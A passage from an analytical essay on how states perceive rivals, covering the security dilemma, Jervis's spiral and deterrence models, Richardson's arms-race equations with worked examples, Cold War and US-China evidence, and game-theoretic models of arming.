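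Baroch's best example was Poland, where the communist government had imposed martial law in December 1981 to crush the independent trade union Solidarity. Seweryn Bialer, an American expert, had suggested that Washington recognise Moscow's security interests in Eastern Europe in return for more liberal governments there. Baroch replied that Bialer misunderstood the party, which needed total control at home as well as a buffer against invasion. Brezhnev had just published a treatise calling independent trade unions an absurdity. Baroch was probably right about Brezhnev's generation. The Polish government banned Solidarity later in 1982, and no Western assurance about borders would have changed its mind.

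The argument is weaker on differences among Soviet leaders. Baroch cited a CIA report that treated talk of hawks and doves in the Kremlin as possible Soviet propaganda, spread in private conversations so that Americans would make concessions to help the doves. The Soviets may well have done this. But treating every sign of Soviet moderation as disinformation makes the belief in Soviet hostility impossible to disprove, as Dulles's reasoning did, and Gorbachev took office three years after the paper appeared. Baroch also cited the former ambassador Charles Bohlen, whose 1973 memoirs rated ideology as important in Moscow as it had been in 1934. In the 1950s, however, Bohlen had told Dulles that doctrine had little to do with how the new leaders behaved.

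The American record of the 1961 Vienna summit, which Jervis quotes at length, gives some support to Baroch's general point. Kennedy proposed that the two countries compete in ideas without harming each other's vital interests. Khrushchev asked whether he meant that communism should exist only where it already did. Khrushchev believed that history would make communism spread, and that agreeing to leave things as they were made as little sense as agreeing to stop an idea. Kennedy had wrongly assumed that Khrushchev had some status quo in mind.

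Writers on China now raise the same worry. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for American policymakers and security officials, compares American and Chinese habits of perception and judgement so that they will not mistake one for the other. Seeing a rival as different does not guarantee accuracy either, since the enemy image also presents the rival as different.

### The security dilemma

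Two states can become enemies without either making any of these errors. John Herz, a German-born political scientist who had emigrated to the United States, named this problem the security dilemma in a 1950 article. The historian Herbert Butterfield described something very similar at about the same time, and Robert Jervis later developed the idea in the most detail.

No authority above states can enforce agreements. A government that fears a rival cannot call the police, as a householder who fears a neighbour can, so it has reason to arm itself.

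A state cannot be sure of a rival's intentions, and even good intentions may not last, because governments change. For the same reason, Jervis adds, a state cannot credibly promise to stay peaceful itself.

Most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence. A state that buys tanks to protect itself therefore frightens its neighbours, who buy their own, leaving the first state no safer than before and possibly less safe. Jervis wrote in a 1976 passage, reprinted in the NonZero Newsletter, that states arming for defence "get too much and too little": too much because they can now attack, too little because others arm in response.

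A simple calculation shows how suspicion of a peaceful state can grow. Suppose country B wants only safety, but country A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is aggressive, which is odds of 1 to 4. B then buys tanks. A believes that an aggressive state would do this nine times in ten and a peaceful one six times in ten, so the odds rise by half and A's estimate rises to about 27 per cent. A buys tanks in reply, which frightens B into buying more. If A interprets each purchase the same way, by B's fourth purchase it puts the chance that B is aggressive at 56 per cent.

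A's mistake was the figure of six in ten. Had A understood that its own tanks frightened B, it would have expected a peaceful B to arm almost as readily as an aggressive one, and it would have learned almost nothing from each purchase. Governments find this hard to see because they know they mean no harm and assume everyone else knows it too. The security dilemma is therefore partly psychological, but Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* also treats it as a rational basis for the spiral, since states that want only security can end up competing even when they reason well.

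Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that the dilemma is less severe when being cheated does little harm, when both sides gain a lot from co-operating, when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Fortresses cannot be used to invade, so a state can build them without alarming its neighbours much. A state that buys bridging equipment when it could have built forts suggests that it may intend to attack.

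### Spirals and deterrence

Jervis used these ideas to build two models of how a state gets into a war it could have avoided. In the spiral model, the state mistakenly takes a firm line with a frightened rival, and each threat confirms the rival's fears and provokes a counter-threat. In the deterrence model, the state mistakenly makes concessions to an aggressive rival, and each concession persuades the rival that its next demand will succeed too, until it demands something its opponents will fight for. According to a course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, the state in both models falsely believes that its policy will make the other side comply. But the models recommend opposite policies, and each policy is dangerous in the situation the other model describes.

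Europe in 1914 is the standard example of a spiral. In 1913 Germany passed a large army bill and France lengthened military service from two years to three, partly in response to each other. Russia was expanding its army and its railways towards the German border, and expected to finish around 1917. The German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, concluded that if war had to come, it should come soon. When Austria-Hungary moved against Serbia in July 1914, Russia mobilised to deter it. Germany's war plans depended on beating France before Russia was ready, so German leaders had almost no time to find out whether Russian mobilisation meant an attack.

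But other facts fit the security dilemma badly. In early July Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever it did to Serbia, which is more than a frightened state needed to do. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted world power and accepted a European war to get it. The deterrence model also has some support, because Britain did not plainly warn Germany until 29 July that it might fight. Historians still disagree, and Jervis remarks that if people cannot decide whether the First World War was a security dilemma, it is hardly surprising that they disagree about the Cold War.

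The 1930s fit the deterrence model much better. Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 against the advice of nervous generals, and France did nothing. At Munich in 1938 Britain and France gave him the border districts of Czechoslovakia, which contained most of the country's fortifications, and in March 1939 he took Prague. When Britain and France promised to defend Poland, he doubted that they would. Reassurance had failed because Hitler was motivated by a desire for territory, not by fear of attack, and he was willing to risk Germany's survival to get it.

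This does not quite prove that firmness would have kept the peace. Hitler wanted a war over Czechoslovakia in 1938 and later regretted settling for Munich, so a harder British line might have brought war a year earlier, though on better terms for the Czechs. Deterrence and conciliation may both fail against such a ruler, so the useful question is when to fight.

Neville Chamberlain's policy came partly from the lesson many British people had drawn from 1914. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary at the time, wrote afterwards that great armaments lead inevitably to war, and a prime minister who believed this would naturally try to calm Germany down. American leaders after 1945 were likewise well prepared for the previous rival, having learned the lesson of Munich, which they constantly cited when dealing with Moscow.

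### Was the Soviet Union content with what it had?

In the early 1960s Charles Osgood, Amitai Etzioni and several other scholars explained the Cold War as a spiral of misperception. Their theory is convincing if the Soviet Union was a status-quo power, broadly content with the existing distribution of territory and influence, and armed only out of fear. Jervis argued in 1968 that they had assumed this and supplied little or no evidence for it. In his view, they disagreed with supporters of deterrence about Soviet intentions, not about values, methods or how states in general behave, and psychology could not establish what those intentions were.

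The charge was fair, but it also applied to the other camp. Advocates of deterrence often assumed that the Soviet Union was aggressive, and some of their evidence was poor. Lebow and Stein describe how a school of American strategists who believed in preparing to fight a nuclear war studied the Soviet journal *Military Thought*, where officers discussed how they might use their forces in different situations. The strategists read many of these discussions as signs of a plan to attack, although American officers wrote contingency plans too.

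Osgood also argued that nobody needed to settle Soviet intentions in advance. He proposed that the United States make a series of small conciliatory moves, announce each one beforehand, invite the Soviet Union to respond in kind, and keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate throughout. Little would be lost if Moscow took advantage of a move, and the next could be larger if it responded in kind. In June 1963 Kennedy did something like this when he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech, and by August the two governments had signed the test ban treaty with Britain. Supporters of Osgood's idea took this as a success, but it is only one case, and the Cuban missile crisis and a worsening quarrel with China had given Khrushchev other reasons to want an agreement.

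The archives that opened after 1991 allowed Jervis to return to the question of whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. If it was, he writes, the records should show leaders on both sides who privately feared attack, saw their own acts as defensive, and would have welcomed a stable settlement if they could have trusted the other side to keep it. He found that this was partly true.

Stalin fits the security dilemma badly. He put pressure on Iran and Turkey, and in 1950 he approved North Korea's attack on the South. Western leaders took the attack as proof that he would run great risks to expand. The documents now suggest that he approved it only because he was convinced the Americans would not resist. If so, he was more cautious than Western leaders feared, but he is a good example of the deterrence model. In most cases where he held back, as in Greece, he expected a strong Western response.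 Maxim Litvinov, a former foreign minister, told an American correspondent privately in 1946 that Western concessions would bring further demands. Jervis finds it hard to see what would have made Stalin feel safe, short of American withdrawal from Western Europe and a largely compliant continent.

The United States, by contrast, already had a great deal and would have settled for it, but its leaders decided early on that they could not be safe beside a strong Soviet Union. An official statement of aims from 1948 called for reducing Soviet power and changing Moscow's conduct abroad, and the government pursued these aims through covert action and propaganda. The motive was defensive, but to Moscow the policy looked much like an attempt to overthrow the Soviet order.

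Jervis calls this a *deep* security dilemma. In an ordinary one, two states could both be safe if they trusted each other, so better understanding would resolve it. In a deep one, both states would settle for security, but what each needs to feel secure threatens the other. On this view, the United States and the Soviet Union did not miss any great opportunities for a settlement. Soviet leaders believed that revolutions abroad were inevitable and that they had a duty to help them, while American leaders believed that losing one country would lead to losing another. These beliefs left little room for a settlement in Africa or Asia.

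By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union could retaliate after any American first strike, and from then on, Jervis argues, leaders on both sides of the nuclear competition were driven mainly by the fear of falling behind. Each suspected the other of seeking superiority to extract political concessions, but the evidence suggests that neither was doing so. The Soviet army in Europe was larger than it needed to be to hold down Eastern Europe and was organised for attack, so Western planners had to assume the worst, and the United States built more nuclear weapons to compensate. Yet Soviet leaders after 1950 had probably never thought seriously of an unprovoked invasion. They kept the offensive posture because few civilians knew much about it and Brezhnev did not like to challenge his generals.

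The spiral theorists were largely wrong about why the Cold War began, but they had a better case about why it became so expensive. Whether a move looks offensive or defensive also depends on how far back one traces its motives. Khrushchev seems to have put missiles in Cuba partly to strengthen his position on West Berlin, which sounds offensive. But he wanted that stronger position to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which sounds defensive. Even an American president who had known all this could not have ignored the missiles.

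### Experiments on Americans and Chinese

Archives on the current rivalry between the United States and China will stay closed for decades, but researchers have tested whether ordinary people in the two countries reason in the way the security dilemma requires. The political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments in both countries and found that they do. Both publics tended to overlook how the other side would see their own country's defensive acts. One abstract of the paper says this tendency was especially marked among Chinese respondents, but the version on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page omits that comparison, so it deserves little weight.

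Kertzer, Brutger and Quek also tested the usual remedy of asking people to take the other side's point of view. It changed which policies people favoured, but often towards escalation. It could backfire when people saw the other country as a threat to their own identity or goals. This makes sense because people can take a rival's perspective with an enemy image already in mind. Someone who is sure that Beijing wants to dominate Asia will reason from that aim when trying to think like Beijing.

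Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested whether people who try to understand another person's fears succeed. Half of 839 Americans rated nine kinds of possible harm to explain why they personally found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous. The other half had to guess the ratings of people who were worried about the issue. Guessers who thought the issue dangerous themselves did better than chance. Those who did not were no better than chance at guessing within the range of real answers, although their misses were closer than random ones, so they had been trying. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not help. The topics were domestic and nobody was trying to deceive anyone, which should make the task easier than guessing what frightens a foreign government. If the result carries over, an American who sees nothing alarming in American chip controls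 will be bad at working out why Chinese officials are alarmed, even when trying to.

In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Mark Bell and Kai Quek (2025) looked for other ways to weaken the effect, surveying both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider things that theorists expect to reduce mistrust, such as trade between the two countries, the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and how each side's fears feed the other's. None of the prompts made much difference. A prompt in a questionnaire is a weak substitute for years of trade or a treaty with inspectors, so this is better evidence that talking about the remedies doesn't reduce mistrust than that the remedies themselves don't.

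In a 2015 experiment, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents to judge a leader who backed down in a territorial dispute. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary, a leader who cited the harm to China's development, for instance, or accepted United Nations mediation won more approval than one who simply conceded. A leader who gave way to American military threats won less, and nationalists and hawks were the harshest. This is what the spiral model predicts, at least for the public, since the threat made it harder to concede. The experiment cannot show whether a Chinese leader would have given way in private without the threat.

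People may also lean towards the deterrence model before they have thought about the case. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that standing firm and hitting back are intuitive responses, and that careful analysis tends to favour diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment in which people made decisions under time pressure and an analysis of texts by American Cold War officials. *The Damocles Delusion* adds that feeling powerful makes people exaggerate threats, because they rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs. The study draws on experiments in the United States and China and on Cold War texts. If it is right, getting stronger does not make a state less afraid, and a rising state may feel more afraid than a declining one.

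Survey respondents do not make military policy, but Kertzer concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the gap between political elites and the general public. He compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each pair from the same treatment tried on both groups. Making decisions in groups does not seem to reduce bias much. In three large experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, groups showed the biases that favour hawkish choices about as strongly as individuals did, including the tendency to value an offer less because a rival made it.

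## Richardson's equations and what overestimating a rival does to an arms race

Boulding's point that a nation arms against its image of a rival, which may be wrong, fits easily into the equations he was revising. Lewis Fry Richardson, who wrote them, was a British physicist and Quaker known for his work on weather and turbulence. He began trying to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. The equations reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death, when his book *Arms and Insecurity* came out.

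### The model

Suppose two rivals, X and Y, have arms worth x and y. Richardson's model gives the speed at which each country's arms grow:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the top line, dx/dt is the rate at which X is adding to its arms. The term ky means that X builds faster the more arms Y has, and k measures how strongly X reacts. The term −ax represents the cost of arms, because the more X has, the harder its taxpayers find it to pay for more. The constant g represents a standing grievance, such as a lost province, which would make X build even if Y had no arms. If X is content, g is negative. In the bottom line, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for Y.

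Richardson did not think that governments had to behave like this. He described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think" (quoted in Smith, 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). Some governments adopted rules that needed little thought. For years before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

X's arms stop changing when cost balances the other two terms, so that ax = ky + g. Dividing by a shows that each extra unit of arms on Y's side eventually raises X's level by k/a. In the same way, each extra unit on X's side raises Y's level by l/b. So if Y adds one unit, X answers with k/a, and Y answers that with kl/ab. If kl/ab is less than 1, each round of answers is smaller than the one before, and the two countries settle down. If it is more than 1, each round is bigger and they never settle.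 The condition for a stable level is therefore ab > kl. When it holds, the levels are:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

The grievances g and h affect how high these levels are, but they do not appear in the stability condition. When the condition fails, the equations set no limit on arms, so arms grow until something outside the equations stops them, such as a treaty, bankruptcy or war.

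### What a wrong estimate does

For two hypothetical countries, let a and b be 0.5, k and l be 0.3, and g and h be 10. Then ab (0.25) exceeds kl (0.09), so the race is stable, and both countries' arms levels settle at 50.

If X believes that Y has 50% more arms than it really has, X reacts to 1.5y, which has the same effect as raising k from 0.3 to 0.45. If Y makes the same mistake about X, l effectively rises to 0.45 too.

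| Case | k | l | g and h | X settles at | Y settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimate correctly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Both grievances double | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Only X overestimates, by half | 0.45 | 0.3 | 10 | about 83 | about 70 |
| Both overestimate by half | 0.45 | 0.45 | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Both overestimate by more than two thirds | over 0.5 | over 0.5 | 10 | no stable level | no stable level |

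Doubling the grievances only doubles the arms. Two countries that hate each other but count each other's weapons correctly will arm heavily but eventually stop. If both overestimate by half, each country's arms quadruple to 200, and each believes the other has 300. If both overestimate by slightly more, there is no stable level.

An overestimate by only one country is much less dangerous. X's error alone could start a runaway arms race only if X believed Y was nearly three times as strong as it really was. But X's error still raises Y's arms from 50 to 70, even though Y's estimate of X is correct.

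The kind of error matters too. If each country always overestimates the other's arsenal by 10 units, its reaction rises by a fixed 3 units, just as it would with a larger grievance, and both countries settle at 65 units. Errors that grow with the rival's arsenal, however, can destroy stability, for instance when analysts assume that a rival will fill every factory it builds.

In practice, a rival who seems more hostile also tends to seem stronger, as the Soviet Union did to Dulles. Such an enemy image would raise both g and k. Hostility and overestimation are still worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. Better intelligence can correct an overestimate of a rival's strength but cannot settle a grievance over a lost province.

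In a passage reproduced in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, Richardson also suggested that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (g or h) is really defensiveness (k or l). The equations allow an extreme case, which illustrates the spiral model. Suppose both countries are content, so that g and h are −10, but both react strongly, with k and l at 0.6. If each has fewer than 100 units of arms, both disarm. If each has more than 100, both arm without limit, though neither wants anything from the other.

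Richardson tried another version, in which a country reacts to the difference between its rival's arms and its own. Arms levels always settle in this version, because a country that has caught up has nothing left to react to. He did not think it was an adequate account, since arms races do happen, but he had no doubt that rivalry of this kind played some part. Arms levels are certain to settle only if the countries count correctly, because a country that overrates its rival can be level and still believe it is behind. With the numbers used above, both countries settle at 20 if they count correctly and at about 29 if each overestimates the other by half. They never settle if each believes the other is more than two and two-thirds times as strong as it is.

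### Richardson's evidence from before 1914

Richardson tested the model on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The two alliances were of similar size, so he assumed that they reacted equally strongly to each other and felt the cost equally. If so, the model predicts that the yearly increase in the four countries' total spending, plotted against that total, should lie on a straight line.

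The total rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to 204.8, 214.9, 238.7 and finally 289.0 in 1913. The increases were 5.6, 10.1, 23.8 and 50.3. Plotted against the average of the two years' totals, they lie very close to a line with a slope of 0.73 that reaches zero at about £195 million. The positive slope means that reaction to rivals was stronger than the restraint of cost, so there was no stable level. The excess over £195 million roughly doubled every year, from about 4 million in 1909 to 94 million in 1913.

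Richardson took this as good support for his theory, but it is a single line fitted to four points. Smith also explains that quite different models predict the same curve. Spending would grow exponentially if each country's arms industry pushed up its own budget regardless of what other countries did, or if both alliances were responding to a third power. The totals also leave out Britain, although Germany spent heavily on a navy meant to challenge it.

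Adding the alliances together also hides when each side raised its spending. Between 1909 and 1912 French and Russian spending rose by about £30 million, while German and Austrian spending rose by about £10 million. Then in 1913 the German and Austrian total jumped by nearly £29 million, almost all of it German. This looks more like a late German reaction than a steady exchange, and two alliances with identical coefficients would not behave this way. The jump may be better evidence of reaction than the straight line was, though a single jump is limited evidence.

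### Tests on American and Soviet spending

Researchers had decades of Cold War military budgets to study, and the results disappointed most of those who expected to find a race. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as racing. They tested whether one country's past spending helped to predict its rival's spending once the rival's own past spending was taken into account. In most pairs it did not. Where the two budgets did affect each other, Richardson's equations did not describe how.

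Smith reports that most surveys of this literature find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were a partial exception, because their spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted a pattern of action and reaction better than most. That pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

The superpowers may have reacted to each other despite the weak results, because the model implies that a stable race is hard to detect. In the worked example, both countries settle at 50, compared with 20 if neither reacted to the other, so reaction accounts for more than half of their arms. But once they have settled, neither budget moves, and a test that looks for one budget following the other will find nothing. An unsettled race is also hard to identify. If both countries at 50 begin to overestimate each other by half, and the rates are yearly,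 each will have reached only about 109 after ten years. An observer could not easily tell from those ten years whether arms were heading for 200 or would grow without limit.

Budgets may also be the wrong thing to measure. Ward's *Differential Paths to Parity* (1984) modelled American and Soviet arms from 1952 to 1978. Based on budgets alone, it seemed that the Soviet Union was increasing its spending whatever the Americans did, but based on weapons stocks, it seemed to be racing to catch up. The two findings are compatible, since a country that is behind has reason to keep spending even in years when its rival spends less.

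Adam Aboughoushe argued in his 1992 doctoral thesis, *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, that an arms race consists of smaller races between particular weapons. He tested three series of American and Soviet warhead numbers. He found action and reaction in warheads on submarines from 1972 to 1987, and a strong but lopsided interaction in warheads on land-based long-range missiles from 1960 to 1971. He found no interaction in the totals for all long-range warheads from 1967 to 1984.

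The result most relevant to enemy images comes from Ostrom and Marra's *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate* (1986). They noticed that American officials regularly justified higher budgets by pointing to Soviet increases, yet many researchers could find no American reaction. Their model of American budget-making included an *estimate* of Soviet spending, along with public opinion. They found that the United States did react to the estimate, and that this reaction accounted for a large part of the rise in American military spending after 1978. The estimate is the right variable to test because decision-makers cannot respond to a figure they have never seen. An error in it would therefore have affected the American budget directly, as in the worked example.

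These positive findings are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Smith warns that researchers using the model can choose the measure of arms, the exchange rate, the time lags and the years, so someone who expects a reaction can keep changing these until one appears. A negative result can also mislead, because the theory may be right and the choice of measure wrong.

### The explanation from home

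Many critics think the search for reactions starts from a false premise. The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, thought the action-reaction account highly dubious if not completely false, and argued that research on the origins of particular weapons supported him. On this view, arms policy has its own momentum. An air force wants a new bomber because the old one is wearing out, and engineers improve a missile because they have found out how. Factories and the politicians near them want steady orders, and each year's budget starts from the previous one.

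A 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment concluded that Soviet planners responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons they built depended mainly on a huge defence industry's need to keep production steady.

If that is right, it changes what American overestimates could have done. If Y ignores X, l is zero, so kl is zero and the race is stable however badly X misjudges Y. In the worked example, Y would settle at 20 whatever X did, and X would settle at 32 if it estimated correctly and at 38 if it overestimated by half. American exaggeration would then have wasted American money without provoking the Soviet Union. It could have contributed to a runaway arms race only if Soviet planners were reacting too, which is why the size of l has been so contentious.

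### Did American weapons drive Soviet ones?

In September 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained in a speech why he had been slow to deploy anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. If the United States built a heavy ABM system, he argued, the Soviet Union would want enough extra missiles to cancel it out. He called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" (University of Toronto, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). Opponents of new American weapons used versions of this argument for the next fifty years.

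The fullest reply is Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute that generally favours strong nuclear forces. Trachtenberg and Payne are former Pentagon officials. They and Dodge reject the claim that the United States led and the Soviet Union followed, and above all the claim that American restraint would have brought Soviet restraint, though they do not deny that the superpowers influenced each other. They studied eight turning points in American policy since the late 1960s and interviewed more than a dozen former senior officials from both parties.

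Their best case is missile defence. The United States gave up the idea of a nationwide defence and accepted limits on anti-ballistic missiles in the 1972 ABM Treaty. Henry Kissinger told a Senate committee that the treaty would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles. According to Trachtenberg and colleagues, the largest Soviet increase in offensive weapons came after the signing. William Odom, a former head of the National Security Agency, later concluded from a Soviet general's remarks that the treaty had probably let the Soviet Union build more offensive weapons than it otherwise would have, presumably because it saved money on missile defence.

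But American restraint in this bargain was only partial. In late 1966 McNamara, in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, recommended putting several independently aimed warheads on each Poseidon submarine missile and on 400 of the land-based Minuteman missiles. The plan was partly a hedge against a large Soviet ABM system, which the treaty later ruled out. The United States still deployed the multiple warheads, starting in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed about five years later. A good part of the Soviet increase after 1972 is therefore what the action-reaction theory would predict. The study's eight turning points leave out both multiple warheads and the American missile build-up of the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union was far behind and had an obvious reason to catch up.

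That build-up also fits Trachtenberg and colleagues' argument in one respect. McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, but the Soviet Union kept building after it drew level. By the early 1970s it had roughly 1,500 land-based long-range missiles, compared with 1,054 American ones. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan, told Trachtenberg and colleagues that McNamara's limit had contributed to the Soviet build-up by giving Soviet planners a fixed number of targets.

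Trachtenberg and colleagues also trace the 1974 plans for limited nuclear strikes, the Carter administration's 1980 revision of nuclear strategy and the Reagan modernisation to the growth of Soviet forces. The American response was smaller than a simple arms race would suggest. The Reagan administration cut the planned number of new MX missiles from 200 to 100, and only 50 went into service. These cases are evidence that k was positive but modest, though they provide little evidence about l.

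The dispute over medium-range missiles in Europe fits both accounts, depending on where the story ends. The Soviet Union deployed SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe. In response, NATO decided in 1979 to install 108 Pershing II and 464 cruise missiles, and began to do so in 1983. The Soviet delegation then walked out of the arms talks, and Moscow moved more missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Up to this point it was an ordinary cycle of action and reaction. Trachtenberg and colleagues credit the 1987 treaty, which abolished these missiles, to NATO's firmness. They are probably right that Moscow would not have scrapped the SS-20s without getting something in return, but the agreement also needed Gorbachev, who was not in power when NATO began its deployment.

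They argue that Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, did not cause the Soviet offensive build-up, which was already under way. They also argue that it forced the Soviet Union into choices and reforms that helped to bring about its collapse. These claims are in tension, because such choices and reforms would be a very large reaction to an American programme, though not the one critics had predicted.

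There is a similar tension throughout the case. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told Congress that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". This describes a Soviet Union that ignored the United States, which makes l zero. Perle described one that watched closely and built more because the Americans held back, which makes l negative. An American cut would not affect Soviet numbers if Brown was right, but would increase them if Perle was right.

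Richardson's equations may be part of the problem, because they assume that a country that builds three missiles in response to its rival's ten would also give up three if the rival scrapped ten. If states instead respond to a rival's increases but not to its cuts, that would explain why McNamara and his critics could both find evidence for their views. McNamara warned about what would happen if the United States built more, while the study's strongest examples concern what happened when it did not.

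Soviet responses to American cuts varied. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships, and Gorbachev announced similar steps within about a week. Brown's line fits the Soviet conduct of the 1970s but not that of 1991. By then the Soviet economy was failing and Gorbachev no longer regarded the West as an enemy, so the Soviet reaction depended on the image of the West as well as on the weapons.

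Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote a Pentagon history of the competition from 1945 to 1972, by Ernest May, John Steinbruner and others. It found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected the idea that each side simply built in direct reply to the other. The same passage rejects generalisations about "inexorable Soviet designs", which counts against some of the 2021 study's conclusions about a steady Soviet drive for superiority.

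### Three countries

The argument has since moved to China and Russia. In *A Misleading Metaphor*, published in War on the Rocks, Peters, Costlow and Balzer (2024) argue that the United States is not the main driver of either country's nuclear build-up. They want the US government to commission a study of how the two governments decide what to buy. That seems sensible, since evidence on Chinese motives is thin. A statistical study of China's military budget, *Are the Defense Policy and Military Expenditure in China Economically or Politically Driven?*, found that both economic and political factors mattered and that the budget served mainly to keep up with rising prices.

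Smith points out that three countries can form an unstable group even if every pair of them would be stable. In the worked example, each pair settles at 50. But if three such countries each react to both of the others, the pressure on each doubles to 0.6, which exceeds the cost of 0.5, so none of them ever settles, even though all three estimate their rivals correctly.

This depends on all three reacting equally strongly, and China may not. In the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022), Matthew Kroenig argues that a three-way spiral is not inevitable, particularly because China has no history of seeking parity with the largest nuclear powers. He adds that the United States would be better off accepting an arms race than risking a failure of deterrence. China's past restraint may not continue, however, as its arsenal has been growing quickly in recent years.

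## Two sides that prefer disarmament and still arm

Richardson's equations describe how governments react to each other's weapons but leave out what the governments want. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, starts with what they want. In the simplest version, each side either arms or reduces its weapons, and its choice depends on how it ranks the four possible outcomes.

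### The prisoner's dilemma

For most of the Cold War, the usual model of two sides that prefer disarmament and still arm was the prisoner's dilemma. The mathematician Albert Tucker gave it that name in 1950, in a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

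The table applies this to two nuclear powers, A and B. Scores run from 4 for a side's favorite outcome to 1 for its least favorite, with A's score first in each cell.

| | B reduces | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A reduces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B reduces, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by reducing. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by reducing. A therefore arms in either case, and so does B. Each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had reduced. Better intelligence would not help, because neither side has misunderstood the other.

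The psychologist Morton Deutsch, who ran many experiments with this game, thought it captured the race for the hydrogen bomb. American leaders believed that if Soviet scientists got the bomb first, Moscow would test it and try to profit from it, and Deutsch thought they were probably right. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. If Sakharov was right, building the bomb made sense for the United States, though both countries were worse off afterwards.

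Governments decide every year whether to arm, so a rival can punish cheating later. This gives them a reason to co-operate that they would lack if they decided only once. Matching, which means doing whatever the rival did last time, can keep two players co-operating for a long time. But two matchers who begin by arming will go on arming.

### The perceptual dilemma

The American psychologist Scott Plous thought that the superpowers' real preferences no longer fit this table. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he called their situation a perceptual dilemma. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) gives three conditions for such a dilemma. Both sides like mutual reductions best, both see disarming while the other arms as the worst outcome, and each believes that the other would most like to arm alone.

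The true scores might then look like this:

| | B reduces | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A reduces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

But A knows only its own scores. It credits B with the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, so the game looks like this to A:

| | B reduces | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A reduces** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A believes that B gains by arming whatever A does. A therefore expects B to arm, and it arms too, because it would then get a payoff of 2 for arming and 1 for reducing. B makes the same mistake about A and also arms. Each then sees the other arm, as it predicted. Both end up with their second-worst outcome, although neither wanted an advantage and both reasoned soundly from what they believed.

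If A is unsure whether B will reduce its arms, A's choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B reducing. Reducing gives A 4 if B also reduces and 1 if B arms, which averages 1 + 3p. Arming gives A 3 if B reduces and 2 if B arms, which averages 2 + p. Reducing is therefore better when p is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, reducing averages 1 + 2p and arming averages 2 + 2p, so arming is better by one point however much A trusts B.

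The figure of one half assumes that the four scores are evenly spaced, but a government that feared a surprise attack would score disarming alone much lower. If that score were −7 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that B would reduce before it reduced its own arsenal. A government could therefore believe that its rival was probably sincere and still be right to keep its missiles. Smaller steps lower the threshold again, because a state that scraps fifty missiles out of a thousand loses little if its rival cheats.

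Correcting one side's mistake is not enough either. Even if American officials had known for certain that Soviet leaders preferred mutual reductions, they would still have expected the Soviet Union to arm for as long as its leaders thought the Americans wanted to arm alone. American officials therefore also needed to know what Soviet leaders thought the Americans wanted.

### Whom Plous asked

For the 1985 study, Plous surveyed US senators. He could not realistically survey the Politburo, so he used stand-ins for Soviet political elites and reviewed both governments' declarations. He concluded that the two sides saw the payoffs differently and that both were mistaken.

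The senators' answers about themselves are the strongest evidence here. Someone standing in for a Soviet leader can report only what he thinks that leader would say, and public declarations prove little. Khrushchev, for example, proposed complete disarmament to the United Nations in 1959 while boasting about his rockets.
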